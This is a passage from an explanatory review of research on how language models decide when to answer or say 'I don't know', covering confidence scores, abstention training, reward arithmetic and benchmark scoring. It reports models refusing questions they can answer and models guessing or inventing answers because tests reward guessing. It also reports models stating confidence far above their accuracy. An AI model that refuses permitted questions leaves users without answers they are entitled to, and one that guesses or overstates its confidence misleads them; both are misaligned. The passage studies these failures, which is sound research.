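Farquhar and colleagues compared scores on six models and five datasets, with answers about a sentence long. The average AUROC was 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.698 for P(True), and 0.691 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning. P(True) improved with model size, so it may become more competitive. Part of the benefit of semantic entropy comes from counting distinct meanings. In Kuhn and colleagues' test on TriviaQA, ten sampled answers had an average of 1.9 distinct meanings when the model's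 answer was right and 3.9 when it was wrong. The count alone had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.83 for semantic entropy.

The grouping can be too strict. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, a model gave the launch date of a television service as 1998 in some samples and as 1 October 1998 in others. The full date implies the year, but the year doesn't imply the full date, so the method counted two meanings and treated the model as uncertain.

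More seriously, neither agreement nor semantic entropy can detect an error that the model makes every time. If it has learned that the capital of Australia is Sydney, all ten samples will contain that error, the entropy will be zero and the system will answer rather than abstain. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect only arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next and which they called confabulations. Its good results on errors of all kinds suggest that confabulations were common in the models they tested.

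Long answers are harder to score, because two biographies may agree on a birthplace and differ on a career. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the claim's score was the average entropy across its questions. This method gave the best accuracy when the system withheld up to about 20% of the claims. Beyond that, a version of P(True) was slightly more accurate.

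### Scores learned from labelled answers

A language model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token it processes, and uses it to predict the next token. A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that uses a hidden state to predict whether an answer is right. It resembles the calibrator of 2020 but uses thousands of internal numbers instead of seven chosen features. A developer needs answers labelled right or wrong to fit the probe, but using it adds almost no computation.

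In Farquhar and colleagues' comparison, a probe had an average AUROC of 0.687, well below semantic entropy. It did worse when they trained it on one dataset and tested it on another. Each dataset supplied only 400 training questions, which is few for fitting the probe's many weights.

Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptation with Self-Evaluation to Improve Selective Prediction in LLMs*, trained language models to evaluate their own answers. In one of their examples, a small model answered that vitamin C helps regulate blood clotting, when the correct answer is vitamin K. Ordinary fine-tuning makes right answers more probable but can leave some wrong ones probable too. Their method, ASPIRE, keeps the model's weights unchanged and adds two short learned sequences of numbers to its input. The first improves the model's answers. The model then generates several answers to each training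 question, and the second sequence is trained to make it label each one "correct" or "wrong". The final score combines the probability of the label "correct" with the length-adjusted probability of the answer.

In use, ASPIRE needs only one answer per question. On CoQA, it raised AUROC to 0.803, from 0.746 for the best earlier method. The area under the accuracy-coverage curve rose less, from 91.2% to 92.6%, because that measure also depends on how often the model is right. Chen and colleagues worked with small models, and their method is meant for developers who have training data for one particular task.

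### GopherCite

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind assistant that used a learned score to decide when to say "I don't know". GopherCite was built from a language model with 280 billion parameters. It sent the user's question to Google Search, read the results, and supported each answer with a word-for-word quotation.

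For each question, GopherCite wrote up to 64 candidate answers and kept the one that a second, smaller model, called a reward model, scored highest. People had compared 33,242 pairs of answers, and the reward model learned from these comparisons to predict which answer they would prefer. If the highest score was below a threshold, the system replied "I don't know". The language model itself always attempted an answer, so the developers could change the coverage by moving the threshold, without retraining the model.

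Human raters counted an answer as good if it was a plausible reply and the quotation supported it. On factual search queries, 80% of answers were good when the system answered every question, and 90% were good when it declined just under a third of them. On questions from a forum where people ask for simple explanations, declining some questions raised the share from 67% to 80%.

These figures also imply that the system withholds some good answers when it abstains. Out of 100 factual questions, it would give 80 good answers if it answered them all. If it answers only 70, it gives 63 good answers, so the 30 it withholds include about 17 good ones. For the explanation questions, the same calculation gives about 11 good answers among the 30 withheld. The tests were small, with 115 and 121 questions, so the percentages are uncertain by several points.

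An answer that meets this standard can still be false. Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, and its answers were rarely truthful even when a quotation supported them. A web page may repeat a myth or describe a fictional world. The reward model received only the question, the answer and the quotation, so it had little basis for detecting that a source was wrong.

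### The scores compared on the same models

Zhang and colleagues compared four scores on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using three sets of short factual questions. The models first reasoned in writing and then gave a final answer. These are the averages at matched coverage over the nine combinations of model and dataset, with a mean coverage of 56%:

| Score | Extra work for each question | Share of withheld answers that were wrong | Risk |
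|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding at random | none | 55% | 55% |
| Mean log-probability | almost none | 59% | 54% |
| P(True) | one short prompt | 75% | 38% |
| Semantic entropy | ten more answers, then grouping | 85% | 31% |
| Probe | almost none, after fitting | 85% | 31% |

The random row, the risks for the first two scores and the probe's 85% come from arithmetic on the published figures.

Zhang and colleagues found that using mean log-probability to decide which answers to withhold was barely better than withholding them at random, although the probability of the answer had worked well for PaLM on clear questions. A likely cause is that they averaged only over the tokens of the final answer. The model has usually stated the answer in its written reasoning by then, so it repeats that answer with high probability whether it is right or wrong. A developer who uses this score with a reasoning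 model should first check it on labelled questions.

The probe did much better here than in Farquhar and colleagues' test, perhaps because it had more data. Zhang and colleagues had 5,000 or 10,000 training questions for each dataset and used most of them to fit the probe. At some other levels of coverage, the risk with semantic entropy was about one percentage point lower. With that much labelled data, the probe is still the better choice for most purposes, because the language model doesn't have to write ten more answers to every question.

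But Zhang and colleagues fitted a separate probe for each dataset and tested it on questions of the same kind. The earlier transfer results from Kadavath and Farquhar suggest that a probe could lose much of its advantage when users ask about something new. Semantic entropy needs no labelled answers to compute, so it is safer when the developer doesn't know what users will ask. Both scores still need labelled questions to set a threshold. The method that Dong and Shinnou describe for guaranteeing an error rate works with any of these scores. Further training for accuracy can also weaken some of them.

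### Judging a question before answering it

All the scores in that comparison require a written answer. Yang and colleagues tested whether a model could do as well by judging the question alone, which would avoid writing answers that the system then withholds. As described earlier, untrained models could not. On mathematics with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, agreement among five answers had a macro F1 of 0.78 and semantic entropy had 0.75, both close to that of the lowest token probability in a single answer. This result fits the example of a sentence with one doubtful year.

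After reinforcement learning, the same model scored 0.80 by judging the question alone, and wrote only about 151 tokens per decision. This is good evidence that a model can learn to predict its own failures, but it doesn't directly measure the risk of the answers given. On mathematics, attempting a problem counted as the right decision if the model solved it at least once in five attempts, so a model could get credit for attempting problems it usually gets wrong.

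A probe on the question's hidden state scored 0.71 for this model, compared with 0.85 for reinforcement learning over three training runs. The probe's advantage is that it leaves the model's answers unchanged, whereas training the whole model can damage them. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned six models to output only the decision, with no reasoning, the models kept an average of 34% of their original performance on mathematics. Reinforcement learning preserved nearly all of it.

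## Training a language model to say "I don't know"

GopherCite's language model always attempted an answer, and the system used a separate score to decide whether to show it to the user. In abstention training, the model itself learns when to write "I don't know".

### From ChatGPT's caution to a reward for abstaining

When OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT, it listed wrong but plausible answers among the model's limitations and gave three reasons they were hard to fix. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies and learns from the scores they receive, but there was no source of truth to base the scores on. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions that it could answer correctly. And supervised training, in which a model imitates replies written by people, misled it, because the ideal reply depends on what the model knows rather than what the writer knows. ChatGPT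 could also claim not to know the answer to a question, then answer a slight rewording correctly.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, expanded on the third reason in a talk in April 2023. The Decoder reported that one of his examples was a training question asking for the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, with the answer "Solo". If the model has already read about the film, it learns to state a fact it knows, but otherwise it learns to answer without knowing and may go on to invent answers to other questions. The people who write the training answers can't tell which of these the model will learn.

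Schulman thought that imitation could teach a language model how to express uncertainty, and that reinforcement learning would have to teach it when to express it. At the time, OpenAI's reward scores came from a separate model that predicted which of two replies people would prefer. The scores did not usefully measure how much better the preferred reply was, so training on them could not teach the language model how much worse a wrong answer is than an abstention.

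In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Goldberg (2023) restated Schulman's argument and suggested that training could give a very high score for a right answer, a medium-low score for abstaining and a strongly negative score for a wrong answer. Goldberg expected this to be hard to get right. A model that never writes "I don't know" can't receive the score for it, so training might have to start with some imitation. The model might then learn to abstain too often.

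Readers of the essay raised two objections. One was that training which adjusts the whole network might teach the model the missing fact. The essay partly answers this by arguing that memorising one answer does no harm, but that the training is meant to change how the model handles other questions, and only the habit of guessing would carry over to those. The other objection was that OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT models made things up more after reinforcement learning than after supervised training alone. But InstructGPT learned from people's preferences between replies, so this result is little evidence about a reward that penalises wrong answers.

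### Relabelling the questions a model gets wrong

Two supervised methods from 2024, R-Tuning and Idk-SFT, deal with Schulman's problem by first testing the model's knowledge. The developer asks the model every training question and checks its answers. Idk-SFT then uses "I don't know" as the target reply for questions beyond the model's knowledge. R-Tuning, as Zhang and colleagues implemented it, keeps the correct answer in every target reply and adds "I am sure" if the model was right or "I am unsure" if it was wrong. When the trained model outputs "I am unsure", the system counts that as an abstention.

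These labels do not account for Chow's reject cost. If the model learns them well, it will normally write "sure" when its chance of being right is above 50%, whether an error would lower a quiz score or harm a patient. The labels also describe the model as it was before training, so a developer has to collect them again for each new version.

Zhang and colleagues tested R-Tuning on the same models and questions as the four confidence scores. The models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before answering. They trained each model separately on Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. R-Tuning's average risk over the nine combinations was 29.0%. At the same coverage, withholding the original models' answers with the highest semantic entropy gave a lower average risk, 23.6%.

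### Rewards of +1, 0 and −1

TruthRL, a reinforcement learning method published in 2026, needs no labels collected in advance. The model writes several replies to each training question, and a judge model compares them with the reference answer. A right answer earns a reward of 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1.

The learning algorithm, GRPO, scores each reply relative to the others in its group. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, sets how strongly training makes that reply more or less likely. With five replies to each question, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the advantages look like this:

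| Replies to one question | Right answer | "I don't know" | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 right, 1 abstention | +0.5 | −2 | |
| 2 right, 1 abstention, 2 wrong | +1.1 | 0 | −1.1 |
| 1 abstention, 4 wrong | | +2 | −0.5 |

The same reward of 0 therefore discourages the model from abstaining on questions it usually gets right and encourages it to abstain on questions it usually gets wrong.

In principle, the abstention reward should control coverage. By Chow's rule, rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 imply thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%, so a model trained with the highest reward should answer far fewer questions. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model for each reward, with these coverages:

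| Model and questions | Reward −0.5 | Reward 0 | Reward +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Natural Questions | 51.7% | 50.6% | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5, PopQA | 19.5% | 19.7% | 23.2% |
| Qwen2.5, TriviaQA | 73.9% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3, Natural Questions | 50.1% | 50.5% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3, PopQA | 20.3% | 20.1% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3, TriviaQA | 79.1% | 78.1% | 76.7% |
| Llama, Natural Questions | 74.2% | 77.5% | 75.5% |
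| Llama, PopQA | 38.2% | 43.4% | 45.5% |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 91.7% | 90.1% | 92.4% |

Coverage varied by less than five percentage points in eight of the nine rows. In the ninth, Llama on PopQA, coverage rose by seven points as the reward for abstaining increased, when it should have fallen.

A system that follows Chow's rule with a threshold of 75% can't have a risk above 25%, but the models trained with a reward of 0.5 exceeded that in six of the nine settings, with risks of up to 39%. This rules out a harmless explanation for the small changes in coverage, which is that the models were nearly certain about every question and so few answers fell between the thresholds.

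Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 with a wider range of rewards for abstaining. The model answered nearly everything when the reward was −1, the same as for a wrong answer. Coverage dropped abruptly at −0.9, which implies a threshold of only 5%. Raising the reward further, to −0.75, −0.5 and 0, changed coverage little and not always in the expected direction.

### Why the size of the reward hardly matters

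Dividing by the standard deviation can explain much of this pattern. If a group contains only two kinds of outcome, its advantages depend on which outcome has the higher reward and how many replies had each, but not on how far apart the two rewards are. Changing the abstention reward from 0 to 0.5 or −0.5 therefore leaves every number in the first and last rows of the table of advantages the same. The change affects only groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. In the middle row, the advantage of abstaining would be +0.4 with a reward of 0.5 and −0.4 with a reward of −0.5.

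The same arithmetic fits the abrupt change near −1. When the reward for abstaining is exactly −1, four wrong answers and one abstention all get the same reward, so no reply has an advantage and the model learns nothing from the group. At −0.9, the abstention's advantage returns to its full value of +2.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) analysed a related case in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, where the penalty for a wrong answer is λ and the model has nearly stopped answering a question. Each group then contains at most one answer among the abstentions. With five replies, that answer's advantage is +2 if it is right and −2 if it is wrong, whatever the value of λ. Training therefore encourages any answer with more than a 50% chance of being right. With λ at 4.5, Chow's rule would require a chance of at least 82%.

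Che and colleagues also identified a more serious failure, in which a model learns to abstain on everything. Let *p* be the probability that the model attempts a question, *q* its chance of being right if it does, and *v* the raw output that determines *p*. Developers usually add a penalty of strength β, called the KL anchor, for moving away from the original model. If *v* started at *v*₀, basic reinforcement learning changes it at a rate of

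*p*(1 − *p*) × [(1 + λ)*q* − λ − β(*v* − *v*₀)].

The first two terms in the brackets are the expected reward for answering, and the last is the anchor's pull towards the original model. Both are multiplied by *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is one half but only about 0.001 when *p* is 0.001. Once the model has almost stopped answering, neither the reward nor the anchor can do much to make it answer more often.

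This would not matter if the model learned a separate *v* for each question, because with a weak anchor each *v* would settle close to Chow's rule. But a network uses the same weights for all questions, so what it learns from one affects the others. Suppose it has a 90% chance of being right on half of the questions and 20% on the rest, and λ is 4.5. The average reward for answering is then 0.45 on the first half and −3.4 on the second. The losses outweigh the gains, so an update that affects all the questions equally makes the model abstain more, even on those it usually gets right. As it does so, the average reward rises from about −1.5 towards 0, and training appears to be steadily improving the model.

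Che and colleagues tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, on a mixture of easy and hard questions for which answering everything would lose marks. The model had to begin each reply with one of two tokens, one for answering and one for refusing. Within ten training steps, its median probability of attempting 500 questions that it could answer fell from almost 1 to below 0.01 in all three runs. When forced to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

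A control experiment removed the reward signal from the hard questions and kept everything else the same. The median stayed at 1, so the reward signal from the hard questions had caused the model to stop answering the easy ones. These runs used an algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so this failure is separate from the loss of control over the threshold. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, stayed collapsed for about 6,000 more and then recovered. Its median returned to 1, but the mean reached only 0.65, so many questions remained unanswered.

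The TruthRL models in Zhang and colleagues' experiments did not collapse like this; their lowest coverage was 19%. On PopQA, the original Qwen2.5 would get only about 20% of the questions right, so answering all of them would lose marks on average, but the trained model still answered about a fifth of them. Che and colleagues point out that a collapse happens only if answering loses marks on average, but that such a loss does not guarantee a collapse. The division by the standard deviation better explains TruthRL's narrow range of coverage.

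### Rewarding a confidence report

Che and colleagues' remedy is to remove abstention from training. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. With *Y* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

α*Y* + 1 − (*Y* − *c*)².

The squared term is the Brier score, which is best on average when *c* equals the true chance of being right. The developer applies a threshold to *c* only when the system is in use, and so can change the reject cost without retraining.

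The α*Y* term stops the model from raising its reward by answering badly. Without it, a model with a 30% chance of being right would earn 0.79 on average by reporting a confidence of 0.3, but could earn 1 by giving an answer certain to be wrong and reporting 0. With α set to 2, the first option earns 1.39 on average and the wrong answer still earns 1. Che and colleagues showed that with any α above 1, the expected reward rises with accuracy across the whole range.

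Training the 1.5-billion-parameter model this way raised coverage from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. A small added layer read *c* from the hidden state, much as a probe does, so the experiment did not test whether a model can learn to state its confidence in words. The collapse also needs to be tested in other settings, because Che and colleagues designed the question mixture to produce it and did not let the model phrase its refusals freely.

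### Stating the penalty in the prompt

A model that could adjust its own threshold on request would not need retraining for each reject cost. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether ten models from 2025, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, could do this. The prompt offered 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and stated a penalty for errors that ranged up to 100 points. With a 100-point penalty, the model should answer only when it is at least 99% sure.

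The models hardly changed how often they abstained. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, they kept answering almost everything even when this greatly lowered their scores. Also telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues also asked the models to state their confidence, then applied Chow's threshold to the stated numbers. For penalties of 10 or more, this improved every model's average score on Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-5-mini's rose from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But all ten scores remained below zero, the score a system would get by abstaining on every question. The stated confidence was far too high. GPT-4.1-mini's averaged 91%, and differed from its accuracy by 84 percentage points on average.

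### What abstention training improves

A reward that barely controls coverage could still teach a model which questions to decline. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing each trained model with the original model plus a threshold, at the same coverage. With an abstention reward of 0, TruthRL's average risk was 26.9%, compared with 31.3% for the original models with a threshold on semantic entropy.

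TruthRL could achieve a lower risk by giving more right answers or by withholding more of the wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues split the risk accordingly. If the original model's error rate is *r*₀ and the coverage is *c*, then

risk = *r*₀/*c* − *A* − *D*(1 − *c*)/*c*.

Answering ability, *A*, is the number of errors that training corrects minus the number it introduces, divided by the number of questions answered. Distinguishing ability, *D*, is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong. A threshold doesn't change any answers, so its *A* is zero.

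For Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA, the published figures imply roughly these counts for every 1,000 questions:

| | TruthRL | Original model with semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers from the original model | 398 | 398 |
| Questions withheld | 273 | 273 |
| Wrong answers among those withheld | 235 | 237 |
| Net errors corrected by training | 45 | 0 |
| Wrong answers given to users | 118 | 161 |
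| Risk | 16.2% | 22.1% |

The threshold chose what to withhold slightly better than TruthRL did. TruthRL had the lower risk only because it answered more questions correctly.

The averages over all nine settings show the same pattern. Of the questions TruthRL declined to answer, the original model would have got 84.3% wrong, about the same as the 85% for semantic entropy in the earlier comparison of scores. TruthRL's answering ability was positive in every setting and averaged 5.1 percentage points. TruthRL had a large advantage in distinguishing ability only over weaker scores, such as mean log-probability.

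The formula is an imperfect measure of distinguishing ability because it scores the withheld questions using the original model's answers. If TruthRL learns the answer to a question that the original model got wrong and still abstains, that counts as a good abstention. Training corrected more answers than it spoiled, so this probably inflates TruthRL's score. It therefore doesn't weaken the finding that TruthRL was no better than semantic entropy at choosing what to withhold.

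### Training for accuracy, then setting a threshold

If better answers are the main benefit, a developer could train only for accuracy and leave abstention to a threshold. Zhang and colleagues did this with the same training questions and the same algorithm, but gave a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. They then fitted a new probe to each trained model. These are the average risks at matched coverage over the nine settings:

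| Method that sets the coverage | Its own risk | Original model, semantic entropy | Accuracy training, semantic entropy | Accuracy training, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, reward −0.5 | 27.3% | 31.0% | 27.0% | 25.9% |
| TruthRL, reward 0 | 26.9% | 31.3% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, reward +0.5 | 28.1% | 31.4% | 27.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

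UCPO, another reinforcement learning method from 2026, adjusts the advantage of abstaining during training to keep coverage from collapsing. Like R-Tuning, it did worse than applying a threshold to the original models.

Accuracy training with a probe had an average risk 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's, and its risk was lower in 17 of 27 comparisons. The results differed greatly between models. On Qwen3, the model that reasons at length, its risk was lower in all nine comparisons, by an average of five points. On the two instruction-tuned models, its risk was lower in eight comparisons and higher in ten, and was 0.3 points higher on average. Five of those ten were on TriviaQA, including all three that used Qwen2.5, where its risk was 1.4 to 2.4 points higher. Four were on PopQA and one was on Natural Questions.

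So for ordinary instruction-tuned models, the two approaches are about equally good. The threshold's large advantage on Qwen3 may partly reflect a poor result for TruthRL. On PopQA, all three TruthRL Qwen3 models had a higher risk than the original model with semantic entropy at the same coverage. The stronger argument for the threshold is that one accuracy-trained model can operate at any coverage, while each TruthRL training run gives only one fixed point.

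Training for accuracy can weaken the confidence scores. It raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points in every setting, but on Llama it often made semantic entropy, P(True) and mean log-probability much worse at ranking the answers. The probe's rankings suffered less because Zhang and colleagues refitted it to each trained model. Over all models, datasets and scores, AURC improved in 28 of 36 cases, so the gain in accuracy usually outweighed any loss in ranking.

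Zhang and colleagues also fitted a probe to the answers that TruthRL's Qwen3 models gave when they did not abstain. Compared with accuracy training plus a probe, this combination was worse near TruthRL's own coverage on Natural Questions and PopQA but sometimes better at low coverage, which suggests that abstention training may help in some cases. But the probe can only withhold more answers, so a developer who wants higher coverage than TruthRL's cannot recover the answers that the model never wrote.

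Feng and colleagues had found the same with image networks, where trained rejectors' gains came from better classification. It is unclear how far the new result extends, because the models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, the questions had short factual answers, and each model was tested on the kind of questions it had trained on. Abstention training could have an advantage on unfamiliar questions, where a probe often does badly, or in long answers where the model is reliable on some facts but not others.

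### Where the decision forms inside the model

Probes show that a model's hidden states contain information about when it should abstain, but not why it often answers anyway. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies that traced some invented answers to parts of a network that recognise names. When such a part misfires, the model can answer a question about something it has no information about.

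Nguyen and colleagues searched ten instruction-tuned models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, for the parts that determine whether a model answers or abstains. They used questions that nobody can answer, questions about passages that lack the answer, and questions that require several facts when one of the source documents is missing. They also used comparable answerable questions for each type.

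They measured the decision just before the model writes its first token. They classed tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as "Unsure", as abstaining and all others as answering. The margin is the highest raw output for any answering token minus the highest for any abstaining token. A positive margin means the model leans towards answering, and the margin's sign matched what the model went on to write in 97.6% of cases.

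The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81. But it was positive on 27% of the unanswerable ones, so a threshold of zero was too low for these questions.

A language model produces its output by adding up contributions from its components, the attention heads and small networks in each layer. Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each component and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then applied pressure to open every gate, and separately to close every gate, to find which gates resisted. A median of 5.2% of the components had gates that resisted, and they divided these components into ones that promote answering and ones that promote abstaining.

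The answering components tended to come earlier in the network than the abstaining ones. About two thirds of the way through, they outnumbered the abstaining components by more than two to one, and the numbers became nearly equal only close to the end. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the tendency to answer builds up first, and that the later push to abstain is often too weak to reverse it.

They tested this by making the components' contributions up to three times as strong:

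| | Abstains on answerable questions | Answers unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Normal strength | 32% | 30% |
| Answering components strengthened | 21% | 42% |
| Abstaining components strengthened | 42% | 20% |

Each change reduced one kind of error and increased the other, much as moving a threshold would. At extreme strengths, the answering components almost eliminated abstention on answerable questions, but the abstaining components never came close to eliminating answers to unanswerable ones. This supports the view that the abstaining components are weaker.

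It is less certain that the abstaining components correct mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues identified them by testing whether each component's gate stayed closed under pressure to open, which happened if the component favoured answering more on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. Removing the abstaining components made the models answer more often but barely changed how well the margin separated the two kinds of question. These components may mostly make a model more cautious about everything, the fault OpenAI described in 2022.

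A small classifier that read the selected components made the right decision 81% of the time, 12 points more often than the sign of the margin did. It also reduced abstention on answerable questions from 32% to 13%. An existing detector that reads the full hidden states was right 79% of the time, so locating the components added little accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues did not compare models before and after abstention training, or study wrong answers to answerable questions, the errors that TruthRL penalises.

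## Scoring assistants that may decline to answer

Anyone who ranks assistants by a single number has to decide how to score an abstention relative to a right answer and a wrong one. A developer makes the same decision when choosing a training reward.

### What each score gives for an abstention

Zhang and colleagues point out that the usual scores implicitly assign a value to abstaining. Accuracy, the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, treats an abstention the same as a wrong answer. The joint error rate, which papers on assistants often call the hallucination rate, treats an abstention the same as a right answer. Accuracy minus the joint error rate values an abstention halfway between a right answer and a wrong one.

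Suppose a wrong answer is worth 0 and a right answer is worth 1. By Chow's rule, the value of an abstention on this scale is also the confidence above which answering improves the score:

| Score | Value of an abstention |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0 |
| Accuracy minus joint error rate | 0.5 |
| 1 mark for right, −9 for wrong, 0 for abstaining | 0.9 |
| Joint error rate | 1 |

A model that maximises accuracy should therefore always guess, and one that minimises the joint error rate should answer only when it is certain.

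Zhang and colleagues compare two imaginary models. One attempts 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the other attempts 80% and gets 90% of those right. The last row of this table adds a penalty of 9 marks for each error.

| Score | Answers 5% | Answers 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.95% | 72% |
| Joint error rate | 0.05% | 8% |
| Accuracy minus joint error rate | 4.9 | 64 |
| Marks per 100 questions, −9 for each error | 4.5 | 0 |

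Each model does better on two of the four scores, but none of the scores shows which model is better at choosing what to decline. The second model might also be right 99% of the time if it gave only its most confident 5% of answers. Accuracy on the answered questions alone doesn't show this either, because a model can raise it by answering very few questions.

### SimpleQA and its F-score

SimpleQA, the test on which OpenAI compared gpt-5-thinking-mini with o4-mini, records right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) describe its 4,326 questions, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. People wrote each question to have one indisputable answer that should not change over time. The researchers kept a question only if at least one of four replies from OpenAI's models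 was wrong and a second person independently reached the same answer as the question's writer. From a further check of 1,000 questions, they estimated that about 3% of the questions or reference answers were faulty.

They combined the results into an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy over all questions and accuracy over the attempted ones. With *c* right answers, *i* wrong ones and *n* abstentions,

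F = 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *n*).

On average, a guess raises this F-score whenever the model's chance of being right exceeds half its current F-score, a lower cut-off than the 50% that Wei and colleagues warn about. This is because answering one more question adds 1 to the denominator, whether the answer is right or wrong, and adds 2 to the numerator if it is right. GPT-4o had an F-score of 38%, so its cut-off was 19%. As with c@1, the older European measure, a weaker model gains from guessing at lower confidence.

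These are some of the 2024 results, per 100 questions. The last two columns come from arithmetic on the others.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | F-score | Right minus wrong | Marks with −9 for each error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | 9.2 | 44.8 | −5.4 | −390 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | 38.4 | −22.6 | −509 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | 35.0 | 35.0 | −7.2 | −296 |
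| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 19.6 | 75.3 | 8.2 | −14.5 | −171 |

GPT-4o has a higher F-score than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but scores 15 points lower when each error loses one mark. When each error loses nine marks, Claude 3 Haiku ranks first of the four models, although it gave the fewest correct answers. A program that always replied "I don't know" would outscore all four under that penalty.

SimpleQA Verified is a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA with 1,000 questions. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy on it rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's official leaderboard uses the F-score, but Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page reports plain accuracy because it is easier to interpret. Since August 2026, Epoch's prompt has also included an instruction that discourages abstaining. If models follow it, they all have nearly full coverage, which makes accuracy a fair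 comparison of what they know. But the test then doesn't measure whether they can tell when they don't know.

### Why most benchmarks reward guessing

In the OpenAI research paper behind the comparison of gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini, Adam Tauman Kalai and three colleagues argue that scores like plain accuracy are a main reason assistants still invent facts.

The argument starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large amount of text. The model can also be used to classify statements as valid or wrong, based on whether it gives them a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues proved that the model writes errors at least about twice as often as it misclassifies statements. The result requires roughly calibrated probabilities and far more plausible errors than valid replies. Birthdays meet the second condition, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones.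 They also follow no pattern, so the model cannot work out a birthday that is missing from its training text. For facts like these, the error rate should be at least about the share that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% wrong.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, but tests that give 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else discourage this. Suppose two models are identical except that when unsure, one abstains and the other guesses. The model that guesses will score higher on any such test where at least one of its guesses is right.

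Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks to see how common these tests are. Eight came from two popular leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The other two were SWE-bench, which tests software repairs, and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine marked each task, or each part of it, as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real users from 1 to 10. The suggested scores are 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with some factual errors, so here too a partly invented answer may score higher than an honest abstention.

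Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but Kalai and colleagues explain that this is no substitute, because a model that got every question wrong with 0% confidence in each answer would have a calibration error of zero.

The survey shows how popular tests treat abstention, but it does not measure their influence on developers. The tests do give developers an incentive to discourage abstention, though its strength is unknown. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Its gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer about half of the SimpleQA questions even though the main benchmarks had not changed, so a developer can choose to accept a slightly lower accuracy score.

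### Stating a confidence target

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target *t* to the instructions of existing benchmarks. They would instruct the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The penalties match those in the exam marking schemes described earlier, such as 9 points for a target of 90%. (For 75%, the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) For a target of 0, which is ordinary grading, they would ask for a best guess, roughly as Epoch's instruction does.

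Negative marking is old, but the proposal is new in stating the penalty in every prompt, and in doing so in the tests that developers already care about. If the penalty is hidden, a model that often declines to answer will score best at some penalties, and one that rarely declines at others. If the prompt states the penalty, one model can score best at every penalty by changing how often it answers. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. A tester can check it by comparing the rates of right and wrong answers at several penalties, without asking the model for a probability.

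Kalai and colleagues, in the paper and the OpenAI article that accompanied it, reply to several objections:

- **More accurate models will stop making things up.** Some questions have no answer that anyone could find, so accuracy on real questions will never reach 100%.
- **Search will solve the problem.** Ordinary grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing, and search doesn't prevent mistakes such as miscounting the letters in a word.
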